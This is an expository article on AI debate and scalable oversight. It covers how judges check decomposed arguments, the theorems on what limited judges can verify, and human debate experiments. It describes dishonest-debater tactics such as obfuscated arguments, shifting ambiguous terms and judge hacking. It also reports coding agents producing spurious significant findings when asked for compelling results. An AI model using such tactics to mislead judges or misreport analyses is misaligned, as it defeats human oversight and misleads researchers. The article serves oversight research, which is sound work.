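# Argument structure in AI debate and scalable oversight: whether judges can check the parts of an argument

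## Why hard answers are broken into claims a judge can check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, give reliable feedback on the work of a more capable AI system. Developers need such methods because they train AI systems by rewarding outputs that people rate as good, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, trace the difficulty to human judges' limited skill and time. A supervisor with little of either can still be useful if somebody breaks the answer into smaller claims and presents a few that the supervisor can check. Debate, the best-known proposal, works this way, as do several of its rivals.

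The feedback can be used to train a system so that honesty is its best strategy, or to check a finished system for false or harmful output. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) separates these two uses. Both are still largely confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

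### A paper that nobody has time to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Suppose an economist gives such an agent employment records from two neighbouring states, one of which raised its minimum wage, and asks how the increase affected employment. The agent inspects the data, writes code, tries several models and writes a paper concluding that the increase reduced teenage employment. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, already used coding agents regularly.

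Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that runs for twelve hours, replaces one or two weeks of human labour and sends back something like a research paper. A reviewer who wanted to check the whole paper would have to redo much of the work. Such an agent makes many small decisions that another analyst might reasonably have made differently. Some of the rules it ought to follow are not in its instructions. Li and colleagues give the example that an analyst should not compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one.

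Reading the finished text is a poor substitute for redoing the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and that training helped them little. A manuscript can also look better than the research behind it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) covers 117 computer science papers that agents wrote on their own. The papers looked competitive when reviewed from the manuscript alone, but none reached the standard of a leading venue once the review included the code and other artifacts, along with manual audits. Newer agents may well write better papers, but a reviewer with only the manuscript would still have trouble telling whether the research was better.

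### Debate, the judge, consultancy and recursion

In debate, a second AI system with the same abilities as the one under review helps the reviewer check its work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. For the minimum-wage paper, one system (by convention Alice) defends the finding and another (Bob) attacks it. They don't have to show the judge the whole paper, because the rules let debaters reveal small parts of an answer that is too long to read. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical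 question. The claim can fail, for instance, when a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate.

The judge is the person or weaker model that decides the outcome. Judging should take less skill than debating. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can count the score at the end of a game between two masters without being able to find any of their moves. Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, since human time is expensive. All of this depends on the judge being right often enough. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among their key assumptions, meaning that human or simulated human verdicts reliably reward correct answers on the questions that reach the judge.

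In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it but hears no opponent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Nobody proposes it as a good method of supervision. Experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so in half of the sessions the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer.

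Recursive oversight applies the same step repeatedly. Alice supports her claim with several smaller ones, Bob disputes one of these, Alice supports that one with still smaller claims, and so on. In this form of debate, the judge rules only on the last and smallest dispute. The full argument for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. The hope is that a path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two other methods, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as splitting a hard evaluation into subproblems that people can supervise and recombine.

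### The parts of a decomposition

A decomposition is the division of a claim into subclaims whose truth should settle the claim. The aggregation rule says how it does so: perhaps all the subclaims must hold, perhaps most of them. A subclaim can have a decomposition of its own. Where the dividing stops there is a leaf claim, which the judge checks directly. Part of the minimum-wage paper might come apart like this:

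- **Claim:** The rise in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment. *Rule: all three subclaims below must hold.*
  - **Subclaim:** Teenage employment fell in the state with the rise, relative to its neighbour. *Rule: both leaf claims must hold.*
    - **Leaf claim:** The data file records teenage employment in both states, before and after the rise.
    - **Leaf claim:** The agent's code, run on that file, returns the fall printed in the paper.
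  - **Subclaim:** Without the rise, teenage employment in the two states would have moved in parallel. *Rule: most of the leaf claims must hold.*
    - **Leaf claims, 99 of them:** This published paper is correct and supports the assumption of parallel movement.
  - **Leaf claim:** The significance test in the code returns a p-value below 0.05.

The example of the 99 papers adapts an illustration by Li and colleagues, in which a reader would accept a statistical modelling assumption if a majority of correct published papers backed it. In their formal version, Alice divides a claim *x* into subclaims *y*₁ to *y*_q and states an answer *z*₁ to *z*_q for each. The rule takes those answers and returns a verdict on *x*, which must be right whenever the answers are right. If every claim splits into *q* subclaims for *d* levels, the tree has *q*^*d* leaf claims. Ten subclaims per claim over four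 levels make 10,000 leaf claims, which is why no protocol of practical interest has the judge check them all.

The rules in the example tree differ in how much damage one error does. Support for the top claim is conjunctive, so one false subclaim defeats the conclusion. Support for the assumption of parallel movement is cumulative, so it can survive some false subclaims. If 66 of the 99 papers back the assumption, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. But a majority rule does not always provide this margin. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers. A single bad paper then overturns the vote, so her argument fails as easily as a conjunction of 50 claims. The difference is large for a judge who will see only one or two leaf claims, because sampling finds an error more easily when many are needed to change the conclusion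 than when one is enough.

Here, "defeats" means removing the support for a conclusion, which may still be true. If the agent's code has a bug, the paper no longer supports its conclusion, but the minimum wage may still have cost teenagers jobs. The formal definition is stricter. Its rule determines whether the claim is true or false, so if the rule requires all subclaims to hold, one false subclaim makes the claim false. Most arguments in social science fit the looser meaning.

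### Three ways a decomposition can fail

A leaf claim may be false, as when the paper reports a fall of 4% but its code returns 1%. Errors like this are the easiest to deal with because the check is mechanical, and machines can now do a good deal of it. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents given the original data and code reproduced a large share of published findings. The 99 leaf claims about other people's papers are harder to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. If a judge cannot tell whether a paper is correct, the claim about it was treated as a leaf too early and must be divided further.

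A conclusion can also lack support even when every leaf claim is true. Suppose the agent estimated the effect for adults, teenagers and a dozen other groups, then wrote about teenagers because their result looked strong. The file is complete, the code returns the reported fall, the test gives a p-value below 0.05, and the literature supports the assumption. But the p-value no longer has its usual meaning. When there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty, so twenty independent tests on groups with no effect have a roughly 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one.

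Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents returned a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Asking for a compelling finding encourages this behaviour, so the figures are little guide to how an agent with a fixed plan would behave. However, an agent need not search for good results on purpose to cause the problem, because looking at the data before settling on an analysis is enough. To detect the problem, the researchers rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable. No leaf claim in the example tree covers whether the agent chose its analysis before seeing the results. Someone who noticed this gap could add the subclaim "the agent chose to study teenagers before it saw any results", and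 the judge could then check it and find it false like any other claim.

An analysis can also leave out its aggregation rule. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with twenty independent runs each. An analyst needs a rule for getting from many estimates to one verdict, for example that four of six estimates must be negative and statistically significant. When the researchers told the agents to seek findings in favour of the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported it rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. The agent had mostly omitted the rule rather than loosened it. This result comes from one agent on one question, under a blunt instruction, but human analysts show something similar without such a prompt. Across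 73 research teams that worked on the same data, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

Finally, a word may change its meaning between levels. In the example's top claim, "employment" means the number of teenagers who have a job. Suppose the data file's "employment" column counts hours worked, and that employers cut teenagers' hours but dismissed nobody. If the word means jobs throughout, the leaf claim about the data file is false. If it means hours throughout, the leaf claims are true but don't answer the economist's question. Fixing the meaning therefore turns the problem into one of the other two failures. Until then, each level looks fine on its own, and a judge who rules only on the last subclaim in a recursive debate never sees two levels together.

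Social science terms often have several meanings, so a writer can establish a result under one meaning and state the conclusion under another without writing a false sentence. In the immigration study that Alizadeh and colleagues used, "immigration" could mean the stock of immigrants in a country, the flow of new arrivals or the change in that flow, and "support for social policy" could mean the answer to any of six survey questions or a composite of them.

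### What a judge has to be able to do

The example tree came ready-made, but most AI output is free text with no markings to show the claims or how they depend on one another. One expert who reviewed an agent-written paper for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) complained that the prose was hedged "often to the point of obscuring what was actually done and found". Argument mining is an attempt to recover this structure by automatically identifying the claims and premises in a text and which of them support or attack others. It matters for oversight because a judge can hardly assess how an argument breaks into claims if nobody has laid that out.

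Even when a judge can see the whole argument tree, checking a leaf claim takes a different skill from seeing whether the claims, each read in one fixed sense, add up to the conclusion. Li and colleagues assume people have the second skill. Their framework requires that people can easily verify that the aggregation rule fits the decomposition, and a debater whose decomposition fails that check loses at once. That assumption is a reasonable premise for a proof, but it leaves open whether a limited judge can, in practice, tell a good decomposition from a bad one or can only check single claims.

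## What proofs say a limited judge can verify

Proofs about debate usually model the human judge as an algorithm that must finish quickly, then establish which problems it can settle with help from two strong debaters. In the best-known result, published in 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

Both terms describe how the time or memory a computation needs grows with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³ for an input of *n* symbols. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as feasible, and here they stand for a person with limited time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm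 that keeps reusing its memory can run for exponentially many steps, so most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns.

### A debate over a formula

The theorem rests on the fact that every PSPACE problem can take the form of a logical formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Here is a small one, whose variables can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true):

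∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*)

In words, there is a value of *x* such that, whatever *y* is, some value of *z* makes all three brackets true. Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob denies it. Alice picks the values of the "there is" variables, *x* and *z*, and Bob picks the value of the "for every" variable, *y*. They pick in the order the variables appear in the formula.

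Alice opens with *x* = 1, which makes the first bracket true whatever happens next. Bob sets *y* = 0. The second bracket is then true only if *z* = 1, so Alice sets *z* = 1. The judge puts the three values into the formula, finds every bracket true and rules for Alice. Bob would also have lost with *y* = 1, because Alice would have answered with *z* = 0. But if Alice had opened with *x* = 0, Bob could have set *y* = 0 and made the first bracket false.

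If the formula instead begins ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*, Alice has to fix *z* before Bob moves, and he wins by copying her value. If both are 0, the second bracket fails, and if both are 1, the third fails. This formula is false, so Alice cannot win against a competent opponent. In either debate, the judge checks only the final position. With 100 variables, there would be 100 moves, and the judge would still check only one of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible final positions.

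The final position is the leaf claim of this debate, and the quantifiers supply the aggregation rule, since a "there is" claim needs only one branch to succeed while a "for every" claim needs all of them. Irving and colleagues also describe a debate whose aggregation rule is addition. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. She must also state how many lie below 500,000, which gives a count for each half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits, a single number remains. The judge tests whether it is prime and otherwise only adds and subtracts.

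Bob can follow the error down only if he knows which half contains it. For numbers up to *n* bits long, the fastest exact method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is exponential. Alice faces the same difficulty with formulas. To choose *x* well, she needs to know how the rest of the game would go after every possible reply, and nobody knows a polynomial-time way to work that out for all formulas. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, an honest debater could lose because she cannot find the winning move. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

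### Human judgement as an oracle

The judge in this theorem is an algorithm whose code both debaters can inspect. Nobody has such code for a person's opinion on whether a study is badly flawed, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, which answers a question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. The debaters can consult the oracle too, which in practice means predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's queries use human time. Li and colleagues adopt the same model.

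The oracle also explains why debate uses two AI systems. The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that, without an oracle, a polynomial-time judge can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning one untrusted system, with no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result fails when the computation can consult an oracle, while the debate theorem still holds. Suppose a conclusion depends on thousands of human judgements and changes if any one of them is wrong. A judge questioning a single system would have to check them all, but in a debate the opponent can point to the wrong one.

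Debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Chen and colleagues would like to do without the opponent, and they show that one system is enough for a robust computation, meaning one whose output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one version, the number of queries the judge makes grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers needs some multiple of 100 queries, however many answers it uses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) covers the same restricted kind of computation. An argument with cumulative support can be robust in this sense, but a conjunctive argument cannot, because it fails if any one step is wrong.

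### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocols so that the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even when the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The judge does much less work than either. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the reduced work of both the honest debater and the judge. In exchange, the guarantee covers a narrower class of problems, those that a person could have settled by reading a polynomial-length argument and checking every step, where the protocols require that person to check only one.

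The simplest version assumes that people always answer the same question in the same way. Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one query to human judgement. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. If every step is right, there is no error for him to find. This version relies on cross-examination, which lets participants question separate copies of a debater.

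People often disagree, so a fuller version treats each human answer as random, with some probability of "yes". At each step:

1. Alice reports the probability of "yes", given the steps so far.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute to a random number, so neither controls it, and that number settles the step's answer. It comes out "yes" with the probability Alice reported.
3. Bob accepts the step or challenges the reported probability. A challenge ends the debate.
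4. After a challenge, the judge puts the disputed question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to her number, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never challenges, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the plan, Alice must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She drops one and reports a probability of 3/4 that a person would agree it is flawed. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks raters only about that study. Alice wins if about three quarters of them agree with her, so disagreement among the raters doesn't count against her if she predicted it correctly.

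A dishonest Alice could exploit the tolerance in that comparison. If she shifts each of *T* probabilities by about 1/*T*, no single step looks wrong, but the shifts can add up to a large change in the final answer. To rule this out, the proof requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz. Suppose another oracle replaces human judgement, and its probability of answering "yes" differs by at most δ on any question. The computation's own probability of answering "yes" may then change by at most about *K* times δ. In symbols, for a computation *M*, human judgement *O* and any other oracle *O*′:

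sup_x |P[*M*^*O*(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*^*O*′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup_z |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

Here "sup" means the largest difference, over all inputs *x* on the left and all questions *z* on the right. If *K* is small, slight errors in many judgements cannot add up to a different conclusion.

Every computation of *T* steps meets the condition for some *K* proportional to *T*, but the judge's queries grow with *K*², so the protocol saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. In the best case, *K* and the number of queries stay constant as the computation gets longer.

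"Constant" in the theorem means that this number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be impractically large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement for the one disputed step. A tighter proof would probably reduce this a lot, but the judge has to compare probabilities to within 1/600. Estimating a probability near one half that precisely in a poll would take roughly 350,000 answers.

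The guarantee is also probabilistic. The protocol is complete in the sense that an honest Alice wins with a true claim at least 60% of the time, and sound in the sense that a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 60% to about 98%, but take up to 101 times as much work.

A bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the argument in steps a person can check, and an AI system may have learned shortcuts that no person can follow. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, addresses this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer.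 That may still be far too long, since squaring a million steps gives a trillion. Alice could write the short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes, but this fails when her argument is obfuscated and neither debater knows which step is wrong. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to handle that case.

### How many bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work differently, by how much the judge has to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the input and the debate transcript together, and still be sure of the right verdict. It proves that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm an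 advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length.

The logarithm comes from the number of bits needed to identify one gate in a circuit. Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates, with two inputs each, computes a function. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the index of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the log₂ *s* bits of that index, then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a problem in PSPACE, the two debaters first hold a debate of the 2018 kind. Then, instead of having the judge run the final check, they debate the circuit that performs it in the same way. That circuit has polynomial size, so the logarithm of its size is at most a constant multiple of log *n*.

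If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. This is because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions over all possible debates. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is the minimum, because log₂ of a million is about 20. If the judge's circuit had a trillion gates, their method would take up to 43 queries, which is still very few, but 40 of the 43 bits read would only specify where the judge should look.

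A count of bits also leaves out most of what makes judging hard for a person. In the minimum-wage example, the answer to "this published paper is correct" takes up one bit of the transcript, but checking it could take weeks. The count also omits the background reading a person would need to understand a disputed step. The judge in the proof knows the whole circuit, including the kind of gate at each position and where its inputs come from, but a research paper doesn't come with a comparable description of its argument. The debaters again have unlimited computing power and can write very long transcripts. The model has no human-judgement oracle either, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave adding one as an open problem.

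### Whether worst-case results fit learned systems

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that classes such as PSPACE are the wrong measure for AI systems. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If so, no AI system is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, appears to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. On this view, an AI system's advantage over people lies mostly in what it has learned. They add that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

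The point about hard cases is correct for the 2018 theorem, as Irving and colleagues had already conceded. It is much weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater needs only polynomial time. A worst-case guarantee may also be stronger than a learned system needs, but it covers every input, so it doesn't depend on optimistic assumptions about which questions will come up.

The point about training is harder to answer. The doubly-efficient protocols need debaters who predict human answers very accurately, and their designers acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. Lechner and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and have to learn how the actual judge decides from the verdicts over a series of questions, without ever seeing the true answers. In an example they constructed, opposed debaters can get half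 of the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake.

Errors by the judge make learning harder still. Suppose that, with a perfect judge, the best learner cannot avoid *d* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge's verdict is wrong in *k* rounds, there are cases in which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never get that low.

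But these are worst-case results too. They assume a learner with unlimited computing time and an environment that chooses questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, and the damaging examples are artificial. If worst-case analysis is a poor guide to what learned systems can do, it is an equally poor guide to how badly they will learn. The objection therefore gives little reason to expect debate to fail in practice. It does identify a gap in the earlier proofs, which show that honesty is a winning strategy but not that training will produce honest debaters. Experiments that train debaters are needed to find out how much this gap matters. Even when debaters are honest and the verdict is correct, they can still choose which true claims to present, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

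### When the judge or the rule is wrong

The proofs about debate also assume that the judge is right about every leaf claim. In the oracle model this is true by definition, because the correct answer is whatever human judgement returns. Making the oracle's answers random allows for disagreement between people but not for mistakes they share. If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by reporting 3/4, and the study stays out of the meta-analysis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate can handle an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

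The simplest debate protocol cannot tolerate even rare errors by the judge, because the outcome depends on a single step, which Bob chooses. Suppose a tree has 10,000 leaf claims and the judge is wrong about ten of them. If the judge checked one leaf claim at random, it would be one of those ten in only one debate in a thousand. A dishonest Bob who knew the judge's weaknesses could steer every debate to one of them. Judge hacking means winning in this way, through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

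The proofs also take the aggregation rule as given. Both debaters and the judge accept the formula, the addition of prime counts, the circuit and the plan for the meta-analysis, which are fixed before the debate begins. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes the plan herself and justifies each part, and Bob can ask the judge to rule on any justification. People then have to judge whether the parts support the conclusion, and the model again assumes they do so correctly. For the minimum-wage paper, the judge would have to say whether the three subclaims are enough to show that the rise reduced teenage employment. The judge would say yes if they did not notice that none of the subclaims covers when the agent chose its analysis.

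## Human debates in tree form and the problem of hidden flaws

Debaters in the proofs argue over a formula or an agreed plan, which people arguing in ordinary language don't have. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether debate could still work without one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If an employer pays him according to how good his answers look to a layperson, he has little reason to get them right. Rules that push a human expert towards honesty in front of a lay judge might do the same for an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. The team therefore had people who knew some physics play the role of the AI systems, and people who knew little physics judge them.

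### Physics questions and lay judges

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight in water and melts into that much water. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

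At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with others who had seen nothing, or only a single explanation of a right or wrong answer, but dropped the plan, partly because the workers rushed. The debates still didn't work reliably when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. This suggested that the rules were as much to blame as the judges, so the team began debating mostly among themselves and changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic succeeded.

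The work continued into 2020 with a wider group. In August, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side. She also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Judges had five minutes for the final round. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano report that online workers again judged badly until the team screened them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition kept out people who might have solved the debate question on their own.

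### How a round ran

Under the 2019 rules, a round started with a claim and an objection to it. Both debaters wrote at the same time. Each supported their side with two to four smaller claims, within 250 characters, and then objected to the other's claims or to how they fitted together. A debater could accept an objection, which then became part of their own argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round. When no challenged objections were left, or the debate reached its maximum depth, the judge ruled on the final claim and objection, and that ruling decided the whole debate.

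Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. They then debate whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one "between 5 and 10", which the judge can settle by hand. The judge can also assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so anything both debaters accept counts as true, and a debater caught in a lie loses.

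Who chooses the objection for the next round matters a lot. In 2019 the team had no rule for this, so it let the dishonest debater choose, as a worst case. It later considered having each debater propose an objection and picking one at random, and eventually it required debaters to give something up in exchange for the choice.

### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater's easiest tactic was to dodge. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Explicit claims and objections made dodging harder, because each objection was attached to one claim and the dishonest debater had to either accept or challenge the objection.

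Dishonest debaters could still build a misleading argument from explicit claims that were all true. Barnes and colleagues say that the dishonest side often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who has to pick one claim to attack cannot win against such an argument. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given the questions and answers so far. The honest debater can take the debate into that question and argue that the claims don't support the answer.

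In a debate over the minimum-wage paper, this rule would let Bob accept all three subclaims and still argue that they leave out when the agent chose its analysis. But he has to notice the gap, and the judge has to follow his explanation. Barnes and Christiano list the rule as a solution without reporting how often judges decided such questions correctly, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a lay judge can tell when claims support an answer.

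The team also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true and instead asked which of two answers was better, because some claims are hard to classify as true or false. For example, people disagree about whether to call "The king of France is bald" false, since France has no king.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two (5 and 7), but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but there is only one (7). A debater who never says which meaning applies can use the first to defend the count of two and the second to defend adding it to the three.

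The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with air inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the whole iceberg, including the air, does not. The honest debater could hardly explain this in 250 characters to a judge who was new to the subject.

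The team's answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater ask what an opponent's earlier statement meant by questioning a copy of the opponent saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

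Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters had to approximate one. In one method, whenever an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the point where the disputed term first appeared and replayed the debate from there, which works only if both sides act in good faith. Another method brought in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate. In the first version of this method, which the team had not tested, a second teammate had to guess which of two answers came from the person without the later context, and a correct guess won the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a side that expected to lose should always demand a guess. By December 2020, the first teammate just answered the questions.

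When the next step was picked at random from the two debaters' proposals, a debater could also keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. An honest debater who knows where the error is can accept several deductions, reach the error and win the points back, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. If neither debater is willing to lose points, the debate ends. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that draws worried the team as much as dishonest wins, because debates that mostly end in draws would be useless for training.

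Finally, debaters could gain by claiming to be more certain than they were. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. But suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose forecast is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's real belief gives the best average score. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, or about 0.09 points less on average.

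Debaters must also account for how claims depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore let the honest debater assign A a probability of 50% and B a probability of 0% if A is true.

### An error that neither debater can find

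Conditional probabilities let the honest debater accurately say that something is wrong, but not where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could exploit this, and they had no rule to stop it. They illustrate the problem with the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is the 617-digit product of two large primes, which are easy to multiply but extremely hard to find from the product.

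The honest debater says RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. Some tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and she defends one of them with a two-part proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies every number the test identifies as composite is composite. The dishonest debater says RSA-2048 has no such factors, and he splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she could always pick the false one, she could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range, using about a thousand correct choices.

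The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but he cannot tell which. If both debaters keep dividing their claims, the judge eventually faces a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Such a claim is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so a judge who checks it will nearly always find that it holds.

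Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking her proof is far easier than factoring the number, so her opponent's failure to find an error in the proof is evidence that it has none. Her failure to find a factor gives his argument no such support. A commenter asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest proof. That would work for a short proof, but the problem arises only when both arguments are too long to check in full.

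An obfuscated argument is therefore a problem only when the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a competent opponent would have found any error her own argument contained. If she could, her opponent's failure to point one out would count in her favour, as with the proof about RSA-2048.

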